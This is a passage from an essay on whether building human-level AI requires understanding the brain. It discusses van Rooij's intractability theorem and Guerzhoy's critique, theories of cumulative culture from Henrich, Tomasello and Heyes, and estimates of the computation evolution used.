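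Byrnes similarly distinguishes the brain's learning algorithm from the knowledge it acquires over a lifetime. Engineers would not have to decode that knowledge to copy the algorithm. In present-day AI, a programmer can understand the code that trains a neural network without being able to explain the billions of parameters it produces. In the terms used for evolution and the brain, engineers would need to understand the outer process but not the inner one.

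To write that one line, however, somebody must already know that the circuit's job is to produce a rhythm. The crab's rhythm also changes with temperature and hormones, so a fixed sine wave reproduces only part of what the neurons do, and deciding whether the rest matters takes some understanding of the animal. For the parts of the brain that do the reasoning, researchers haven't agreed on what function the code should carry out. Byrnes shows that engineers may need to understand far less than there is to know about the brain, but not how much less, or how long it will take to find what they need.

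Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, would expect evolution to produce a baffling brain whether or not a simple design for intelligence exists. Suppose, for illustration, that we initially put the chance of a simple design at 50 percent, and that evolution would produce a baffling brain 95 percent of the time if a simple design exists and always if none does. On finding that the brain is baffling, we should lower our estimate to about 49 percent.

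Kokotajlo agrees with Moravec that flight had to wait for better engines, and suggests that the size of a neural network and how much it is trained may play a similar role in AI.

Refuting this argument doesn't justify optimism, because Allen and Greaves had other reasons for pessimism, including the poor record of AI programs up to 2011. The history of flight also partly supports their view. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested about 200 small model wings in it, so they knew a good deal about lift by the time they flew, even if they knew less about birds. AI developers have a somewhat similar tool, since they can measure a model's error on text that wasn't in its training data. But this error only reflects the abilities that affect it.

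### Neuroscience as a guide

Many neuroscientists hold a milder view, that studying brains is the best way to improve AI but is not necessary. The best-known argument for this view is a 2023 *Nature Communications* article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and colleagues. They call the combined field NeuroAI and want governments and companies to invest in its basic research.

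Zador and colleagues argue from evolution. Animals have been moving about, finding food and coping with surprises for more than 500 million years, whereas language is recent and belongs to one species. They think AI has concentrated too much on the recent abilities and neglected the older ones that support them. Hsu made a similar point about frogs and monkeys. Zador and colleagues therefore propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave as skilfully in a physical environment as its living counterpart. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam.

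An AI researcher can accept all this and still doubt that neuroscience will produce the next improvement. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) records a workshop speaker saying that machine-learning engineers mainly worry about things such as model architecture and the quality and variety of training data. The speaker then cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to hold them back in the long run, and that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake them.

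Sutton's lesson is a stronger argument against copying the brain's particular solutions than against copying its way of learning, because a learning algorithm is itself a general method. But people who think neuroscience is the best guide to building AI would still have to show that a year of studying brains improves AI more than a year of experimenting with AI itself. Past ideas from neuroscience can't settle that, because AI researchers may already be using the most useful ones.

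The strict view has become harder to defend over the last fifteen years. In 2011 Allen and Greaves had good reason to dismiss the from-scratch route, because most AI programs did one narrow thing. Since then, developers have built models that write software, translate and answer questions in hundreds of subjects, without any detailed scientific account of cognition. They understand the training algorithm but only partly understand how the trained model works. This is strong evidence that many abilities don't require the prior understanding that Allen and Greaves asked for. It doesn't refute the strict view, because no one has yet built human-level AI and 2045 is still some way off. A defender can say that training produces a convincing imitation of some abilities but will never produce a whole mind.

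### An attempted proof that training cannot work

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues have tried to prove something close to this view in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour exists in principle. They then ask whether anyone could find such a program by learning from examples.

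They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with things people might do in them. The examples contain no errors. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task, which the paper names AI-by-Learning, has these ingredients:

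- Each situation s is a string of at most n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that would be human-like in situation s.
- K is the greatest length the finished program may have, which stands for the memory available.

Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. Ingenia needs to succeed only with some probability δ(n). Both δ and ε must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

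The required accuracy is extremely low. If four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice would be right 0.39 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n² over chance, the program would have to be right 0.40 percent of the time.

The result, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in general with resources that grow only as a fixed power of n. Exponential growth is eventually much faster than that. At n = 20, n² is 400 and 2ⁿ is about a million, while at n = 100 they are 10,000 and about 10³⁰. The theorem holds even if the finished program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding it.

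The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a supply of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

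Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could use it on the puzzle in four steps:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program, because the method succeeds only some of the time. If each run had a 1 percent chance of success, 500 runs would all fail less than 1 percent of the time.
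4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that an AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one of its general capacities, such as language or reasoning. They call today's systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improve. When a system looks human-like, they infer that nobody has tested it hard enough.

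They also reject Moravec's hope that engineers could build a mind in pieces. If engineers could quickly make every piece and fit the pieces together, they would have a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

Van Rooij and colleagues also doubt that understanding the mind will make it possible to build one. They call the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it "makeism", and they want psychologists to use computation to state and check theories instead. But they see no way to automate either explaining minds or creating them. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding would eventually make human-level AI possible, whereas Van Rooij and colleagues value it for its own sake.

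### Which data the proof covers

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but can be any distribution that a fast program can generate in the proof. The method Ingenia needs has to work only on human behaviour, so it might be useless on Perfect-vs-Chance, whose strings and labels needn't resemble anything people do. Step 1 above therefore assumes a far more powerful method than the one whose existence is in question.

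Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof does not depend on the data being about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing computer vision, and "prove" that no network can learn to classify them. Networks have done so since 2012. The same proof would imply that no network can learn to tell whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to learn.

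As with the NP-hardness that Baum cited, a problem that is hard in its worst cases can still be easy in the cases that matter. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is a classic hard problem, but there is a fast method for formulas in which every clause has only two terms. A proof that human behaviour can't be learned would have to use some fact about human behaviour, and the theorem doesn't use any.

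Van Rooij has suggested that the proof is less permissive than this makes it sound, because it considers only distributions that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that the restriction still allows a great deal that people never do, such as labelling examples with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it.

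Some human behaviour might be unlearnable because a person with pen and paper can follow almost any algorithm, including a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. If the examples include the person's written working, the task may become much easier to learn, and if they include a computer program for the algorithm, it probably becomes easy. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, nobody could learn the task, but we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that failure.

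Guerzhoy thinks any repair must also deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which helps it learn natural images but not arbitrary labels. No single bias suits every possible distribution, but one that suits human behaviour might exist. Guerzhoy claims only that no proof has ruled this out.

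This objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a proof about human-level AI.

A narrower result still holds: no single method can learn every distribution a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, has since accepted Guerzhoy's objection for publication as well. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Olivia Guest restate the result without discussing the objection, and add that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that even astronomical resources wouldn't get technology companies close to it.

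The performance of language models is also evidence against the claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. We can treat written text as a collection of situations and human behaviours, where the words so far are the situation and the next word is the behaviour. A program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce gibberish, whereas current models usually produce something a person could have written. Van Rooij and colleagues would call this a lenient test, and stricter tests do often show differences between models and people. But a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

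### What evolution implies about such proofs

Even a repaired proof would have to be compatible with the fact that human minds exist. Proofs of intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept that such an unlikely event occurred.

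There are two ways out of the dilemma, and both weaken the case against AI. The first is that evolution solved a different problem, because it selected for reproduction and never had to imitate samples of human behaviour. That is true, but engineers don't have to rely on imitation either. Reinforcement learning already rewards models for solving problems in ways that no person has shown them.

The other reply is that intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, while a human mind has a fixed size. Evolution may have needed an enormous but finite amount of computation to produce a mind of that one size. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on an online forum, makes the general point that complexity theory mostly describes the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions and sets no practical bound on what AI or people can do. If so, the relevant questions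 are how much computation evolution needed and whether AI developers can supply that much, and a theorem about growth rates can't settle either one.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that no model will be able to reason successfully in open-ended environments. One reason they give is that these environments are non-ergodic, which roughly means that past averages are an unreliable guide to the future. They dismiss rising benchmark scores, arguing that test questions leak into training data, that many tests are badly made, and that developers target the scores.

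Those are real faults in benchmarks, but evolution is a problem for the main argument. Natural selection had no model of the environments our ancestors lived in, and the brains it produced can't predict those environments exactly, yet people cope with them well enough. To rule out human-level AI, Landgrebe and Smith also need to show that no computer could do whatever brains do to cope. Their opponents appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith see serious problems with this use of it. But even if the principle doesn't hold for every physical process, computers might still be able to reproduce thinking.

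## The view that culture, more than individual brainpower, made humans intelligent

Moravec, Baum, and Allen and Greaves disagree about how hard it would be to build a mind, but they all picture a mind as the work of a single brain. Scholars of human evolution such as Joseph Henrich of Harvard, the anthropologist Robert Boyd, and the psychologists Michael Muthukrishna and Michael Tomasello think this leaves out most of what makes people capable. They argue that people do most of their thinking with knowledge, tools and mental habits that earlier people developed, usually a little at a time. Natural selection's main contribution, in their view, was to make us unusually good at picking these up.

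Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, contrast their view with the idea that inventions come from exceptional individual minds. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that invention happens because some person "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". They reply that more than one person independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection at about the same time, so the ideas each one needed must already have been in circulation. This is good evidence that inventors depend on what others know, but weaker evidence against the importance of individual brilliance, since Newton and Leibniz, who independently invented calculus, were both exceptional thinkers.

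### Know-how that nobody worked out

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes an 1854 expedition in which Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the forests of Darien in Panama to look for a canal route, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. The men's fishhook broke, and they couldn't make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. The Cuna signalled with drums, but the men fired guns to signal to one another, and nobody heard because high-pitched sounds carry badly through forest. Six men died before a British survey party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

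Strain's men had large brains, a shared language and every reason to cooperate, yet they did worse than the local monkeys. Henrich concludes that people depend on inherited know-how even to live as hunter-gatherers. But we hear about such expeditions because they went badly, and a few hungry weeks is little time to invent a way of life. The story shows that intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge, but not how the Cuna's ancestors got that knowledge. They may have worked out much of it by reasoning.

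Bitter cassava is a better example, because common sense gives the wrong answer. The root contains compounds that release cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, so a sensible cook might stop there, but the remaining cyanide does damage over years. Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. After traders took the plant to Africa without the recipe, people there processed it badly and fell ill.

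In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how such a recipe could develop without anybody understanding it. If one household happens to process its cassava more thoroughly, its members are healthier and raise more children. Neighbours copy many of the things successful families do, including the recipe. Practices with large benefits spread quickly, while those with small benefits might take a thousand years. Much of the variation comes from error, as in natural selection.

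Other researchers have asked people about their techniques. Cooks in parts of the Americas add wood ash to maize, which frees the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease. They told interviewers that the ash was simply their custom. Hadza hunters in Tanzania understood some of the mechanics of their bows, but not the importance of compression in the wood, and they had never tried other materials.

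Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in a laboratory in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Volunteers moved four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a sloping rail. According to CNRS, the French national research agency, the wheel goes faster when the weights are closer to the axle, and gains speed sooner when its centre of mass starts higher up. The volunteers took part in chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Afterwards, each person predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

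The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants predicted no better than earlier ones. In a second version, people could also pass on a written theory. Most theories covered only one of the two factors. People who received them explored a narrower range of settings, so a wrong explanation can be worse for a search than no explanation.

The wheel was a small problem, though, and one person with 25 tries might have done as well as five people with five each. Improvement without understanding also doesn't account for all technology. Steam engines came before the science of thermodynamics, but nobody could have built a nuclear reactor just by copying successful people. Boyd accepts in *Can technology improve even though people* (2019) that intelligence is important for human adaptation, but adds that "it is not enough".

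### The start-up problem

Many animals learn from one another, but almost none build up knowledge over generations. Henrich's explanation is that brain tissue takes a lot of energy, so a larger brain has to benefit the animal enough to justify it. An animal could use a larger brain to solve problems by itself or to learn from others, but learning from others helps only if they know something useful. When they don't, an animal that uses its larger brain to learn from others does worse than one that solves problems by itself. So the ability to learn from others doesn't spread, and without it, animals don't build up the knowledge that would make the ability useful.

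Henrich thinks several conditions came together two or three million years ago and got our ancestors past this obstacle:

- The climate began to change at a useful rate. If conditions hardly change, genes can encode the right behaviour. If they change too quickly, what parents know is out of date. Social learning pays best in between.
- Our ancestors were already large-brained apes that spent much of their time on the ground, with hands free to use tools.
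- Predators on the African savanna probably forced them to live in large groups. Henrich guesses at a few hundred individuals but says nobody is sure.

Group size matters because useful discoveries are rare at first. Suppose one animal in a hundred stumbles on a trick worth copying. A group of 20 has an 18 percent chance of containing such an animal, and a group of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Once copying became useful, there was more to copy, which favoured better copiers, and they in turn increased the amount there was to copy.

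The account doesn't require a lucky mutation for language or reason to start the process. But it reconstructs something that seems to have happened in only one lineage, so it is very hard to test. Baboons also have hands, live in large groups on the African savanna, and went through the same changes of climate, but they didn't build up a culture like ours. Henrich can reply that their brains were too small. If so, natural selection had already contributed a lot to human intelligence before culture could begin.

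### Henrich's model of skill and population size

Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population of connected learners a collective brain. Larger and better-connected populations should invent more and lose less knowledge. Henrich (2004) expressed part of this idea as a formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*.

Suppose N people all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets. The typical copier falls short of the expert by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. The copiers' results also vary, and β measures how much. A few may surpass the expert through luck or a good guess.

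Henrich derives the result from a general equation for change under selection, but we can also get there in two steps. Henrich assumes a lopsided distribution of results (a Gumbel distribution), whose average is 0.577β above its most common value. So the average copier is α − 0.577β below the expert. The best of the N copiers is, on average, β ln N above that group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm, and becomes the expert whom the next generation copies. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

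Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The tipping point is N = e^(α/β − 0.577). With α = 7 and β = 1, that is about 616 learners. A slightly harder skill, with α = 8, needs about 1,674.

| Number of learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 7) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
| 616 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
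| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at the easier skill but gradually loses the harder one. More variety in people's mistakes (a larger β) helps, because it gives the next generation better experts to copy. The returns to population size diminish quickly, though. With β = 1, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69, whether the population started at a thousand or a million.

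Henrich designed the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools, which date back at least 18,000 years, became rarer and then disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Over the same period some stone tools became finer. Henrich puts the number of learners for a typical skill at 800 to 1,000 out of an estimated population of 4,000, since men and women learned different crafts and he excludes children.

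With the values in the table, a population of that size would lose the harder skill and keep the easier one. But nobody had measured α or β for any real craft, so the model can explain only the general pattern. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment.

### Whether larger populations really know more

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the evidence. They pointed out that people in small societies learn many skills from their own parents, not from the best practitioner. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or everyone copies the majority, the link between population size and skill disappears.

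They also dispute the Tasmanian story. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are definitely known to have abandoned, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. Henrich had argued that they gave up fishing as well, because fish bones vanish from the sites about 3,800 years ago, but he noted another archaeologist's suggestion that the earlier bones came from seals' stomachs.

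Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation of why some societies have more complex tools. Two supported population size, one covering ten groups of fisher-farmers in Oceania and the other 45 small food-producing societies. The other six didn't, and in most of those the riskiness of the environment predicted complexity better.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]. Change is slower, but the tipping point stays the same. The link with population size disappears only when p is zero, and field studies show that hunters update what their parents taught them by watching better hunters.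 This answers the mathematical objection well. They left their reply on Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on this one case.

Their answer to the six negative studies is less satisfying. They say the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one group doesn't measure when groups are in close contact. That is reasonable, and Henrich had defined N this way from the start. But then a poor fit with census numbers can't count against the theory unless somebody measures the sharing independently.

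Experiments can control who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one from 2013, in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a demonstration of how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net on a computer, then had 15 rounds to draw them. Drawing the net earned more but was harder. After each round, students could see how others in their group had scored and study one person's method. Derex and colleagues reported that larger groups improved the arrowhead more often and were better at retaining the ability to draw the net.

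Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that whether to measure the group or its individual members depends on the question. A group keeps a technique as long as one member can still do it, so a large group may preserve more techniques even if its average member does no better. The group is the right thing to measure when the question is whether know-how survives, although Henrich's formula is about average skill.

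*An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* reports a simpler test in which 80 people, arranged in ten chains, worked on jigsaw puzzles. Each person saw half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, one in some chains and three in the others. The number of pieces solved rose over the generations only in the chains where people saw three. This supports the idea that people gain by combining what several others know.

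More contact isn't always better, either. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that a tightly linked population can settle on a mediocre solution before anyone has developed a better one. For example, over a third of cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, nearly eliminated them for a century.

The number of people sharing ideas probably affects how much know-how a society can keep, but it is still unclear how large this effect was among prehistoric foragers.

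### What children do that other apes don't

Tomasello's version of the cultural view is that people are born mainly with special skills for learning from others. It predicts that toddlers should beat apes only on social tasks, because they haven't yet had time to absorb much culture. If people are instead born with more powerful brains in general, toddlers should beat apes at every kind of task.

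In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same physical and social tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests included following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tests included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

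| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct answers | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, correct answers | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The pattern fits Tomasello's prediction very well, but there are two reasons for caution. Human experimenters ran every session, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the intentions of another species. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average. Human brains mature slowly, so a tie between toddlers and ten-year-old chimpanzees in physical reasoning doesn't show that adults of the two species would be equally good at it without culture.

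Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could solve a puzzle box in three stages, each building on the last. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Of 35 children aged three and four, working in groups, 15 reached the final stage within two and a half hours. One of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours.

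The children also taught one another 23 times, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away rewards 215 times, while the animals did neither. Every child who reached the last stage had copied, been taught or received a gift, and none of the 11 children without such help got that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that culture accumulates because of teaching, imitation and generosity.

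But they hadn't tested children on their own. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine reached the final stage, so the help wasn't necessary. Children in groups did better overall, mainly because more of them got started, which could be a matter of motivation as much as learning.

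Reindl and colleagues use this result to separate two meanings of cumulative culture. Some researchers count any gradual improvement that learners pass on, while others require a product that no individual could have invented alone. The puzzle box meets only the looser definition, but the stricter one matters for the claim that culture takes people beyond their own intelligence.

Animals meet the looser definition in a few cases, and in two 2024 experiments they came closer to meeting the stricter one. Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a box for bumblebees in which a bee had to push one tab aside, for no reward, before a second tab would give access to sugar. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers then trained demonstrators with a temporary reward for the first step, and five of 15 bees that worked alongside a demonstrator learned both steps.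 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia three months with a device that dispensed peanuts to any animal that put a ball into a drawer and closed it. None learned to use it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned.

Both studies show that animals can learn from others something they failed to invent, which many researchers had thought only people could do. Neither shows accumulation, because people designed each solution and taught it to the first animal. In 2012, the primatologist Victoria Horner warned against drawing a sharp line between humans and other animals. She says in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that chimpanzees have the right elements but take longer to invent a behaviour and to spread it, and that cumulative culture in other species is extremely rare if it exists.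 If a bee can copy what it can't invent, the human advantage probably lies less in the ability to copy than in how much we copy, how accurately, and how often we improve on it.

### Whether the ability to learn from others is itself learned

Henrich and Tomasello believe that natural selection gave people specialised abilities for culture. Henrich lists a readiness to trust what others teach over one's own experience, a talent for choosing whom to learn from, and greater sociability. On this account, a simple form of culture came first and then changed our genes, much as cooking led to smaller teeth and shorter colons.

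The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees about the role of genes. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking are mostly cultural products, which children build through dealing with other people. She compares these abilities to reading, which children learn from other people even though skilled readers develop a patch of brain that responds specially to print. She thinks genes make a smaller contribution, which includes a more tolerant temperament, a tendency in babies to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory.

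Imitation is her strongest example. To copy a facial expression, a baby has to connect what it sees with a movement it can only feel. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants through their first weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of the gestures tested, although psychologists had long believed that newborns could copy an adult who stuck out their tongue. Babies could learn to connect the sight with the movement from mirrors and from adults who constantly imitate them.

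Language is harder to explain on Heyes's view. In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language within a few years, with no adults to learn it from. Many linguists take this as evidence that children come prepared for language. But research on the same community also gives Heyes some support. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that its first signers, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, did badly as adults on tests of whether they understood that another person held a false belief. They improved once they had picked up such signs from younger people. So it may well be that culture teaches people a good part of how to understand what others think, and that something in the brain makes a language easy to create.

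The ape comparisons can't settle the dispute, because the children in Herrmann and colleagues' study had already lived with people for two and a half years and had been talking for about one. Their social skills could have been inborn, learned or both. If Heyes is right, fewer specialised mental tools had to evolve between apes and people than Henrich and Tomasello suppose, but general learning still had to improve a great deal.

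### The larger brain

The human brain also grew, to about three times the size of a great ape's. Henrich and Muthukrishna explain this growth with the cultural brain hypothesis. They say our lineage added 56 billion neurons in about two million years, and that selection favoured them for learning from others and passing knowledge on. In their account, as useful knowledge accumulated, a brain that could hold more of it became more useful, and a longer childhood gave people time to learn. Simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues show that brain size and knowledge can increase each other in this way, but other pressures, such as finding food or outwitting rivals, could also have enlarged the brain.

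The timing poses some difficulty for this view. Henrich puts the start of cumulative culture well over a million years ago. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years, and compared them with what apes and untrained people manage. The tools clearly exceeded what individuals might have worked out alone only from about 600,000 years ago, when brains had already grown a great deal. Earlier know-how may have concerned plants, hides or wood, which rarely survive, so there is little direct evidence that culture drove the first stages of brain growth.

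Neanderthals are the best argument that brain size isn't all that matters. As Henrich told Patel, their brains were larger than ours, yet a population of our species replaced them. Their DNA suggests they lived in very small groups, and so had a smaller collective brain. But size is a crude measure of what a brain can do, and we know little about how differently their brains worked from ours.

Experiments with apes raised in human homes, however, suggest that access to human culture isn't enough for a brain that can't absorb it. Around 1950 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their child. After years of coaching she could say about four words, partly because of the limits of her vocal tract. Later apes learned far more signs than Viki learned words, but none came near the language of a three-year-old child.

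The cultural brain hypothesis changes our idea of what the brain evolved to do, but an organ that can learn thousands of words, skills and rules from a few years of watching and listening might be just as hard to design as one that solves problems alone.

### Dividing the credit

Human intelligence can't be divided into a percentage due to culture and a percentage due to individual brainpower, because the two multiply each other, as length and width do in the area of a field. But we can ask which of them explains a particular difference in intelligence.

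The brain explains the difference between Viki and a child in the same house, but culture explains almost all of the difference between an adult today and one 50,000 years ago. The brain has hardly changed in size since then, while people have acquired writing, algebra and the experimental method. Culture has changed how people think as well as what they know. Henrich and Muthukrishna count number systems and fractions among its products, and a person who has learned them can solve problems that an equally gifted person who hasn't could not.

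There is therefore a strong case that culture explains most of the differences between modern people and early *Homo sapiens*, and a fair case that it helped cause our brains to grow. But proponents of the cultural view haven't shown that individual brainpower was a minor factor in what separates us from chimpanzees.

In fields such as medicine or engineering, human-level AI would have to match people with years of schooling. On this view, natural selection produced a brain that could learn such skills from a society able to teach them, so its billions of years are evidence only about how hard it is to make such a learner. People built up the knowledge itself over a few hundred thousand years or so, through copying, error and occasional insight. AI developers won't have to repeat that work if a machine can learn the results from what people have written down.

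## How much computation evolution used, and how much AI can use

Even if culture supplied most of what people know, natural selection had to produce a brain that could absorb it. Several researchers have estimated how much computation that took. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on such estimates, because it works only if computers can match natural selection's search. Forecasters have also used them as a high-end guess at how much computation human-level AI would need.

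The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding two numbers. FLOP per second is a rate, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day performs a total of about 10²⁰ FLOP. Neurons don't do arithmetic in this sense, so every estimate of their computation depends on a guess about how many operations a computer would need to imitate a neuron.

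### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms, because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain probably means running it. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have 10²⁴. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, and their neurons made up less than a ten-millionth of the total.

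The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron is much less certain. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A program that treats whole groups of neurons as units might need a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the simple model.

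Shulman and Bostrom then imagine a computer that replays a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than nature. With the simple neuron model, it needs 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper end matches their most detailed model, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each neuron, but the lower end doesn't follow from their inputs. Their simplest model uses about one FLOP per second for each neuron, which gives 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴. To reach 10³¹, a computer would have to simulate each neuron with one operation every 17 minutes. The printed lower figure is probably a slip, and is too low by a factor of 1,000.

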